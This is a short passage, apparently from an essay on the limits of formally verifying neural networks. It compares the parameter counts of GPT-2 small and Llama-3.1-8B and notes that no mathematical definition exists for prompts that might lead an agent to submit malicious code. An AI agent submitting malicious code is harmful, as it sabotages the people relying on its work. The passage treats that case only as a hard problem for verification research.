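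GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many, and the leading models are larger still. Even if a verifier could handle models of this size, someone would have to define the set of inputs and the failure mathematically. That is easy when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has such a definition for the set of prompts that might lead an agent to submit malicious code.
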